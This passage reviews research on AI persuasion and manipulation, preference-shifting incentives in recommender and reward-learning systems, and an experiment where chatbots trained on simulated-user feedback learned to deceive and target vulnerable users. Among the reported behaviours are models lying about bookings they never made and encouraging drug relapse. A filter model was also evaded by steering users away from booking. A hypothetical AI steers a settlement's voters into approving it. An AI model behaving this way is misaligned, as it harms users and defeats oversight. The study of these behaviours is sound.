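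The first group of human persuaders consisted of 132 members of the public. The second contained the top 87 of 1,154 competitors in a persuasion tournament. The third contained 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. The best persuaders in the second and third groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 19 professional canvassers competed with the AI for similar prizes. The table shows each group's effect relative to a chat about a neutral topic, and how many points better the AI did.

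| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

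Limiting the AI's speed and message length reduced its lead over human debaters more than coaching the debaters did. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

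This suggests that the AI won mainly by saying more, not by understanding people better. The rules of the experiment may have added to this advantage, because people could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Speed would matter much less in Mara's settlement, because human teachers could also present an enormous number of claims over fifteen years, provided they all followed the AI's plan.

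### Whether the arguments have to be true

The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. In the British experiments of 2025, an automated fact-checker rated 81 percent of the AI's claims as more accurate than not. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when the model was instructed to provide information, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. In the most persuasive combination of model and methods, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

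The falsehoods may be a side effect of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it produced more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. But falsehoods did not make the AI less persuasive either. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o then argued either for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking classified 91 percent of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief,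 on a 0-to-100 scale, in three of the experiments.

| Version of GPT-4o | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief in conspiracy theories about as well as it lowered it. The experiments had no control group, but in earlier work with the same method, people who talked to an AI about something else changed their beliefs almost not at all. People also rated the AI as more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, when it supported the theory.

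The third experiment is relevant to raising Mara on selected truths. When the AI was told to argue truthfully, the share of plainly false claims it made in support of the theories fell from 23 percent to 6 percent, and its effect on people's beliefs shrank by about two-thirds. Mostly accurate statements still moved people towards conclusions that were usually false, though the remaining falsehoods may account for some of this. An AI that refused to lie to Mara would probably find it harder, but not impossible, to mislead her.

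The false beliefs were also easy to undo. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory later learned that the AI had misled them, and it then rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its original level. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Both findings are encouraging for people who use AI today, but they would not help Mara, because her AI sets its own rules and would have no reason to arrange a correction.

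### Manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative tactics, such as guilt trips, scare stories and false urgency, make an AI more effective. They recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India for nine studies covering public policy, personal finance and health.

A third of the participants read cards with one-sided information. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, Google's own model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and was told not to deceive anyone. The rest talked to the same model, which again had a hidden goal but was told to use particular manipulative tactics. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison measures what the AI added to ordinary biased information.

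The results differed by subject:

- **Public policy.** Both versions of the AI were better than the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting people to sign a petition. The manipulative version did no better than the other one.
- **Finance.** Both versions beat the cards at changing how people would divide an investment and at getting them to stake bonus money on it. The manipulative version had an advantage only in strengthening a preference people already had.
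- **Health.** The AI was least effective here. The manipulative version reversed more preferences between two food supplements than the cards did, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

The weak results for health may be due as much to the comparison cards as to the AI, because those cards contained what looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive. Results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one population may not hold for another.

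In the policy conversations, the AI instructed to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3 percent of its replies, compared with 8.8 percent for the AI without those instructions, but it was not measurably more persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, while disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were correlated with more. The tactics may not have caused these differences, since the AI might, for example, have tried guilt mostly on people who were already resisting persuasion.

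*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between manipulative tactics and changes in belief when people sought everyday advice. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the AI had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it or steering them towards paid products. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. The paper also cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which an AI with only a hidden aim was nearly as effective as one that also used explicit psychological strategies.

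An inspector who searched Mara's lessons for threats, guilt and false urgency could therefore find very little and still miss most of the influence. The AI's choice of goal and supporting facts may matter more than any trick in the wording.

### From opinions to actions

People give up nothing when they report an opinion on a slider, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI can also change what people do. They compared it with canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each of 2,888 participants received a bonus of £1 and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

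Other behaviour was harder to change. In the Google DeepMind studies of public policy, the AI made people more willing to sign a petition but did not significantly affect whether they would donate to a campaign group. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts. Arguments against a conspiracy theory greatly improved what people wrote, while arguments for one had little effect, even though both had changed their beliefs. Earlier work cited by the 2026 team also suggests that the conversations that change opinions most are not always the ones that lead to political action.

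The donation experiment is the best evidence that AI persuasion can affect real choices, but the stakes were small. People may be more willing to give away a pound they have just received than to abandon a loyalty they have held for years. Mara's referendum falls in between, because marking a box is easy but the consequences could be enormous.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change disappears within months. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained when the British researchers contacted people again after one month. About a third of the effect on American voters remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

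In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people five to ten months after they had talked to an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The team had registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, so its results deserve a little more caution.

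These results look very different from those of the Nazi upbringing, whose effects Voigtländer and Voth could still measure half a century later. But that upbringing lasted years, while most people in the AI experiments had one short conversation on each topic. The experiments therefore leave open what would happen to Mara if the conversations never stopped.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on whether repeated effects add up. Suppose each conversation moves Mara 10 points and 40 percent of that is left a month later. If she had one conversation a month, and each added the same amount, her rating would level off at:

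10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points above where she started

If she had a conversation every day, with the same rate of forgetting, she would go from a rating of 10 to the top of the scale in eleven days, which is hard to believe. Later conversations probably add less than the first, because someone who hears an argument on Monday has less to learn from it on Tuesday. Experiments with single conversations cannot measure how much less they add. The 2026 team names this as a question for future research.

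Repeated contact could also change how much people trust the AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people hard questions about science, logic and probability. Each person then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how often the AI persuaded people.

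When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67 percent of the time if it had always been right and 21 percent of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, they could not tell a good adviser from a bad one by talking to it, and followed the reliable AI 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent. In another experiment with feedback, people followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent.

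The questions were deliberately difficult, and students in a trial run got only 47 percent of them right, so people had little knowledge of their own to check the AI against. Political questions are often hard to check too. A voter cannot easily find out whether a different government would have kept the hospital open, and Mara depends on the AI for nearly everything she learns about its record. People in the experiment had high trust in the AI from the start, and their trust fell only when they saw it make mistakes. The AI could keep Mara from seeing such mistakes.

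### What ten points mean for one person

An average effect of 10 points could come from everyone moving 10 points, or from one person in ten moving from 0 to 100 while nobody else moves. In the conspiracy experiments, when the AI with most safeguards removed argued for a theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average. Only 7 percent of people moved 40 points or more, and most of the effect came from smaller changes. Some people changed much more, such as a participant in the second experiment whose belief in the theory about aircraft trails rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

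The number of votes that change depends on where people start. Suppose a hundred voters will each vote yes if their rating is above 50, and an AI raises every rating by 10 points:

- If the voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, ten of them cross the line.
- If they all start between 41 and 49, all hundred cross it.
- If half start at 10 and half at 90, nobody does.

The same effect could therefore decide one referendum without changing the result of another. In the evenly spread case, ten voters in a hundred moving from no to yes would turn a 50 to 50 tie into a 60 to 40 victory. The 1.9-point effect that remained in the longest follow-up would change about two votes in a hundred, which could change the result only in a very close contest.

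Mara would be hard to persuade before the erasure. If her approval of the AI were 10 and rose by 26.5 points, the gain that the most persuasive combination achieved among opponents, it would reach 36.5 and she would still vote no. But in the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. A few of those who switched would probably have crossed the middle of the scale anyway, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice.

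Steering a person's choices requires more reliable influence than this. An AI that converts about half of the opponents it talks to, on issues most of them have not fought over for eight years, can influence a population but cannot count on converting any particular person.

### The case that people are hard to persuade

Many researchers doubt that AI will transform public opinion. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on the two 2025 studies, describes AI as "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive". Sceptics point to a long record of campaigns that changed few minds, and to evidence that people tell strong arguments from weak ones. If people are not gullible, mass-produced arguments should do limited damage.

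The experiments are evidence against part of this view. If people could reliably recognise bad arguments, the AI should have done much worse when it argued for conspiracy theories, and participants should have noticed when their partner's claims were inaccurate. People may still be good at judging arguments whose facts they can check, but they have little opportunity to check them when a model makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

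Getting people's attention is a more serious obstacle. The volunteers in these studies were paid, and the conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people spend that long discussing housing policy with an AI in their free time. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that, for mass persuasion, reaching more people can matter more than being more persuasive with each one. If an AI could persuade ten of a hundred voters by talking to them all, it would persuade only one if a tenth of them agreed to talk, assuming they were as persuadable as the rest.

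One reply is that hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week for other reasons, sometimes to ask about politics, and an AI with a hidden aim could influence someone who only wanted advice. The studies of hidden aims suggest that this can work in a single conversation. They don't show how often it happens outside experiments, or whether people would keep using a product that regularly pushed them in one direction.

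Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted without changing their minds. People in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not appear in real political settings. A wish to please the researchers would not easily explain why some of the effect lasted for months, or why people gave away their own money. Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them could instead make people more resistant, although studies that labelled messages as AI-generated have not found that the label makes them less persuasive.

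Competition may also protect voters. In a real election, someone who hears an AI's case for one candidate can hear the case for the other from a rival campaign's AI or from a neighbour. The corrective conversations in the conspiracy experiments show that a second conversation can quickly undo the effect of the first. This protection depends on who controls the systems. If most people used one company's models, that company could decide which positions those models will argue for, and both sides would rely on the same supplier.

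Mara's settlement lacks almost all the conditions that support the sceptics' case. She cannot walk away from the conversation, look up a claim elsewhere or hear from the other side. The experiments also used only text, between strangers, and the 2026 team notes that an AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust. This is reassuring for ordinary voters, whose friends and relatives may influence them more than any chatbot, but less so for Mara, because the AI selected her friends.

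## How training can lead an AI to shape what people want

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told an AI what to argue for. An AI might also learn to change people's values without such instructions, because some values are easier to satisfy than others. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, caused by the system meant to serve those wants.

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error, making an action more likely if it leads to a high score, called the reward. When the AI serves people, the reward often comes from their clicks or ratings.

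An AI rewarded for clicks can get more of them by giving people what they want, or by getting them to want what it can easily provide. Designers usually intend it to do only the first, but it receives the same reward for a click in both cases.

### A model in which wants can change

Most mathematical models of reinforcement learning use one fixed reward function, a rule that gives a score to everything that can happen. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the person a different reward function for each state of mind. Their model has five parts:

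- *s*, the state of the world, such as which videos are available
- θ, the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- *a*, the AI's action
- T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that the action leads to a new state of the world *s*′ and a new state of mind θ′
- R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to what happened

The person's new state of mind depends on the AI's action, so the AI can change how the person will judge its later actions. A programmer could treat the state of mind as one more fact about the world, but would still have to decide which state of mind to use when judging the AI's actions.

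Suppose Ines, an invented viewer, watches one recommended video on each of five evenings, and the app's reward is her rating. She loves history documentaries, but good ones are scarce, so she rates the app's choices 1 each. The app could instead start with a clip of celebrities quarrelling. She rates it 0, but it gives her a taste for such clips, which are plentiful, and she rates the next four 3 each. The totals are:

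documentaries: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5

clips: 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12

An app that found the plan with the highest ratings from Ines would choose the clips. But the original Ines would give all of those clips 0, so the plan is worth nothing by her standards. By the fifth evening, Ines might disagree with her original self even about the first clip and give it 3 as well.

| Plan | By her original wants | By her wants each evening | By her final wants |
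|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clips | 0 | 12 | 15 |

### Whose wants should count

Judging each moment by what a person wants at the time seems natural, because the person with those wants is the one who experiences it. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this standard, since they count clicks as they happen. In their example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first dose of conspiracy material at −100, but it changes him, and he scores each later dose at 100. Over three or more steps, converting him is the best plan by this standard, although the original Bob wants never to see such material, even if he comes to believe it.

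Judging everything by what the person wants at the end benefits from hindsight, but it gives the AI even more freedom to shape those wants, because the person's earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this standard. People compare answers after reading them, so an answer can win partly by influencing the reader.

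Judging an AI by what people initially wanted removes the direct reward for making them easier to please, but it can trap them in their old preferences. If a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, it may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to doubt them. If Bob believes in conspiracies when the AI learns his preferences and later stops believing, the AI has an incentive to convert him back. Asking Bob about his preferences again every year might not help, because he could be a believer again by then.

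Serving someone's initial wants can also change what they want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he now scores every step at −10.

Mara would call the settlement a disaster at forty-one but approve of it at fifty-six. Her earlier judgement seems more trustworthy here because the AI produced the later one. But an AI that always served the wants she had at forty-one would have to respect her old distrust even if she had since found good reasons to give it up.

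Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each could either reward unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. The most cautious standard lets the AI act only if the person would consider the action at least as good as the AI doing nothing, whatever state of mind they could end up in. In Bob's case, the only option that meets this standard is doing nothing.

### How far ahead the AI plans

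Changing what someone wants often lowers reward at first, so it may increase total reward only for an AI that plans far enough ahead. Over *H* evenings, documentaries earn the app *H* points and clips earn 3(*H* − 1), so clips earn more in total from the second evening on. If changing Ines's taste took ten evenings without any reward, clips would earn 3(*H* − 10), which is more than documentaries earn only if the app plans more than fifteen evenings ahead.

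Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version for a simple case in which the AI can cause one permanent change in a person's wants. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than it could without the change, causing it is the best plan over a long enough period. The proof assumes the AI is judged by the person's current wants. It also concerns the best possible plan, which a real system may never find.

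Making the AI shortsighted is not a complete solution. A website may win clicks today with misleading headlines but lose its readers' trust next month, and only a system that looks that far ahead would learn to avoid such headlines. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods for its recommendations.

### Learning a goal from people the AI can influence

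Some AI designs learn what their goal should be while they are already pursuing it, for example by asking people. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare this to a child who asks one parent which career to choose and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker earns 10 points, and success as a doctor earns 1. What the child can do depends on what the parents would say:

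- **They would give the same answer, but the child does not know which.** Asking either parent reveals a fact that the child cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable.
- **The child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother, which makes the learning riggable.
- **Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss.** The child cannot make "banker" more likely, so the learning is not riggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the goal depends on whom the child asks.

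In an uninfluenceable process, the probability that a goal is the right one, given what the AI has observed, is:

P(goal | observations) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | observations)

The sum covers every way the world might be. The AI can gather observations to find out which world it is in, but it cannot change which goal is right in that world.

An AI can exploit a process that is influenceable but not riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the program can change its goal so that it earns a point if its opponent wins. The side that must win for the program to earn the point is still equally likely to be white or black, but the program can now succeed by losing on purpose, which is much easier.

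Riggable learning can also give an AI a reason not to ask what its goal should be. Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a simple program that could collect money, as a banker would, or a stethoscope, as a doctor would. It could ask either of two parents which to pursue, and both would have said "doctor". As long as it asked neither, it gave the two goals equal weight, so it collected the money without asking and scored 4.9 points by its own measure. It earned −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. A version that could not influence its goal fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

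If an AI raises the residents of Mara's settlement and aims to do whatever they want, its goal is riggable. It can raise people who want things that are easy to provide, much as the child can ask whichever parent will give the easier answer. It could also make the residents loyal without being told to.

### Hidden incentives

A system may never learn to change people, even when doing so would earn it more reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call this kind of incentive hidden in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, and show that changing the training method can reveal it.

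The researchers first tested this with a game in which a program that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. They set the program to maximize only its score in the present round, so it should never have cooperated, and under ordinary training it almost never did. They then added a second layer of training, which ran many copies of the program and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With large groups of copies, the programs often learned to cooperate. Nobody had changed the reward, but the added layer had selected for programs that gave up points now to gain more later.

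A simulated news service produced a similar result. Users became more interested in whatever topics they were shown, and they used the service more or less often depending on how much they liked what they saw. Adding the second layer of training made the service better at predicting clicks, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Better predictions don't fully explain this change, because above 60 percent accuracy, training with the second layer changed users more than training without it at the same accuracy. The researchers designed the simulated users so that the service could change their interests, so the simulation cannot show how easily real readers change.

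Krueger and colleagues also tried to fix this by moving each program between separate copies of its environment, so that a program that invested in the future would leave the benefits to the next one. This brought cooperation in the game down to nearly its original level in most cases, but it did not work well in the news simulation. A fix that works in a small test may therefore fail in a more complicated setting.

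### Chatbots trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what language models learn when users' approval is the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

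The model learned different harmful behaviour in each of four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users described temptations such as gambling, theft or drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool always failed, and users could not see this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk people out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
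- **Politics.** The model learned to agree even with extreme opinions. Telling people what they want to hear in this way is called sycophancy.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in models from another family, including one with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Even when just 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. In one example, from a model trained with 10 percent vulnerable users, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a little to get through his shifts. The model told him to take it when his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but encouraged him to stay clean when the same profile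 described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

The model learned to target vulnerable users even without a label such as "gullible". It learned even faster when the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. When both groups began with identical messages, the model could distinguish them only by what came later in the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with the others. Half of the users in these follow-up tests were vulnerable, which made the pattern easier to learn than when only 2 percent were.

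The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from simulated users. No real booking service fails every time, and people who try something harmful often regret it. Williams and colleagues reply that a model could learn to give harmful answers even if only a small minority of real users rewarded them. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince real people that its wrong answers are right.

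The chatbots mostly learned to exploit wants and weaknesses that users already had. The advice setting comes closer to a preference shift, because undecided users became willing to act, but the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the team tried training over as many as ten turns, the training became unstable and did not make the model's behaviour significantly more harmful. None of these experiments trained a model to reshape a person over years, as the AI does with Mara.

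### What filters and safety training achieved

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. They tested four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

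In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The veto model often missed this, even though it could see the failed booking and had instructions to look for hidden errors. In the therapy and politics settings, the veto removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed.

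Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey *AI Deception* that attempts to remove deception can select for forms that are harder to detect. The booking result fits this warning, but vetoes helped in other settings, so filters don't always make matters worse.

Mixing in standard safety examples worked less well, doing little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. But they improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which could give developers false confidence. Models trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same on these tests as the original model, probably because the tests contained none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

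The model's written reasoning did not settle whether it meant to manipulate anyone. When the researchers asked it to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to mislead them. Other studies have found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### Flattery outside the laboratory

A real product showed a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In May, the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened another reward that kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't establish how much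 the ratings contributed. Still, the company trained the model on this kind of feedback and released it without noticing how serious the problem was.

The 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues help explain why ratings are an unreliable guide. People rated an AI more favourably when it supported a conspiracy theory, and they could not spot a bad adviser without feedback. Neither team trained a model on these reactions, but a developer who did might reward agreement and confidence more than accuracy.

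Some researchers nevertheless want AI to adapt more closely to each user. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on average preferences produces a model that suits nobody well and neglects minorities. She accepts that personal models could manipulate people or lock in their current values, but thinks developers can manage these risks by applying the same safety limits to every user. Her position paper does not test such limits.

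The results with simulated users are a reason to be cautious about personalisation, because the chatbot did harm by adapting to individuals. Williams and colleagues expect the effect to be worse if each user has a separate model that learns from that user's feedback. But some forms of personalisation, such as remembering that someone prefers short answers, give an AI much less power over a person than learning from everything they approve of.

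### Removing the incentive

Another way to prevent manipulation is to change what the AI earns reward for. Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding an AI only for effects produced through permitted routes. The designers first mark part of the world, which could be a person's preferences, as "delicate", meaning that the AI should not use it to gain more reward. They then calculate the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

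For Ines, the default might be that the app recommends nothing, so she still loves documentaries. Each recommendation then gets the score Ines would give it with her original taste. The documentaries get 5 and the clips get 0, so the app gains nothing by changing her taste.

This requires a good estimate of how Ines would have developed without the app. The estimate may be reasonable for five evenings, but it is much harder to make for someone who has used AI since childhood. For Mara, it poses the same problem as judging whether the AI harmed her.

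Even without the incentive, the app might still change Ines's taste by accident while recommending documentaries for good reasons. Rewarding an AI according to a person's natural preferences can also encourage harmful influence, as with the man who wants to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues add that this kind of reward gives an AI no reason to help people develop better preferences than they would have developed alone.

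Armstrong and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for an AI that learns its goal. If its designers tell it to maximise whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it could put an easy goal in the envelope itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the goal that person would have written had the AI never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

Designers would have to define all of this precisely in advance. They would also lose some ability to correct mistakes, because a learning process that people can change while the AI is running is almost certainly riggable. A developer who wants users to be able to tell an AI that it has misunderstood them may have to accept some risk that the AI will influence what users say.

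### The objection that all useful help changes wants

A good music teacher changes what her students enjoy, and a therapist may help a man stop wanting to drink. An AI that taught or counselled well would also change people's preferences, so a preference shift is not always a fault. Carroll and colleagues accept that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build some systems.

The objection is hard to answer with numbers alone. Suppose the app had played Ines chamber music instead of celebrity quarrels. She finds the first piece dull and rates it 0, then comes to love the music and rates the next four pieces 3 each. Her original self would still have given them all 0. The numbers are the same as before, but many people would now say the app had done her a favour. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the AI's influence on Bob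 look desirable.

One possible difference is how the change comes about. Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. They also distinguish an AI with no incentive to change people from one with an incentive to keep them as they are. A tutor with no incentive to change Ines could explain why a piece of music is worth hearing and let her decide whether she agrees. It would gain nothing from choosing the pieces most likely to make her easy to please.

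Consent matters too. Ines might ask the app to teach her to enjoy chamber music. The model that Carroll and colleagues use cannot directly represent this wish, because its scores apply to what happens in the world and not to changes in what she wants. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could include such wishes.

Requiring consent would separate a course that Ines chose from a campaign she never knew about, provided that the app had not first made her want to take the course. It would also rule out what happened to Mara, who never agreed to the erasure.

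## What manipulation of belief means for AI risk

Premise 5 is that approval from steered people is no evidence that the AI is good. It is about what an observer can learn from Mara's vote, so it could be true whether or not she votes freely. The premise is strictly true only if steered voters approve of good and bad AIs equally often.

An observer often would not know whether the AI was steering anyone. A bad AI has more reason to steer people, since it would probably lose an honest vote. In the table, the observer starts at even odds. Unsteered voters approve of a good AI 90 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent of the time. Steered voters approve 99 percent of the time.

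| Who steers | Approval if the AI is good | Approval if the AI is bad | Probability that the AI is good after one yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Half of bad AIs | 90% | 59.5% | 60% |
| All bad AIs | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| All AIs | 99% | 99% | 50% |

If all bad AIs steer people's choices and no good ones do, a yes vote is slight evidence that the AI is bad, because a good AI leaves people free to reject it and some do.

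Counting more steered votes does not help when every AI steers, because each vote leaves the odds unchanged. But the total might reveal the steering. If each unsteered voter independently has a 90 percent chance of approving a good AI, at least 99 of 100 will approve in only about one in 3,000 such 100-person votes. An AI trying to avoid suspicion would therefore aim for 90 percent approval.

Discovering the steering would also give an observer evidence about whether the AI is good. If 5 percent of good AIs and 50 percent of bad ones would erase their voters' memories and control their upbringing, an observer who initially thought the AI equally likely to be good or bad should, after learning about Mara's settlement, put the probability that it is good at about 9 percent.

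Ratings of real chatbots have a milder version of this problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated with a thumbs up or down. Thumbs up were more common than average in conversations that could distort users' beliefs, in those that could replace their moral judgement, and in those that could make personal decisions for them. The same was true when users seemed to have already adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because they regretted it. Users can't complain about a false belief while they still hold it, as they can about a message they regret sending. The ratings are limited evidence, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

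### Finding evidence that the AI has not shaped

One remedy is to ask people before the AI influences them. At forty-one, Mara would have said that the AI governs badly, and the AI had not engineered that answer. But she could only judge its record up to then, and she might have been wrong. It would be more useful to ask her what a good government should achieve over the next fifteen years, and have someone else check the results. Children born in the settlement have no opinion from before the AI's influence. Outside the story, too, it is getting harder to find people whom AI has not influenced. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

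Another remedy is to keep some people out of the AI's reach. Ten such people, judging the AI independently, would provide more information about whether it is good than ten million steered voters. Suppose they have the same approval rates as before, 90 percent for a good AI and 20 percent for a bad one. If nine of them approve, the odds that the AI is good rise by a factor of about 95,000. If only five approve, the odds fall by a factor of about 18.

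The outsiders would have to know what the AI has done without relying on it for their news. Someone other than the AI would also have to choose them, because the AI could pick people who already admire it. Even if all ten concluded that the AI was plundering the country, the millions of voters it had steered could outvote them.

A third remedy is to ignore approval and look at the facts. Changing Mara's values does not reopen the hospital, so an independent inspector could still count hospitals, prisoners and deaths. But the inspector would need access that the AI could refuse, and the figures would not show how much a fall in crime matters compared with losing the power to remove the government. Some losses might not appear in the usual figures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy that grows quickly while people lose their say over what it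 produces.

Premise 5 is therefore right about approval, but it doesn't follow that nobody could find out whether the AI is good. Whether anyone could find out depends on whether people protected other sources of evidence before the steering began.

### Rulers who use AI to control opinion

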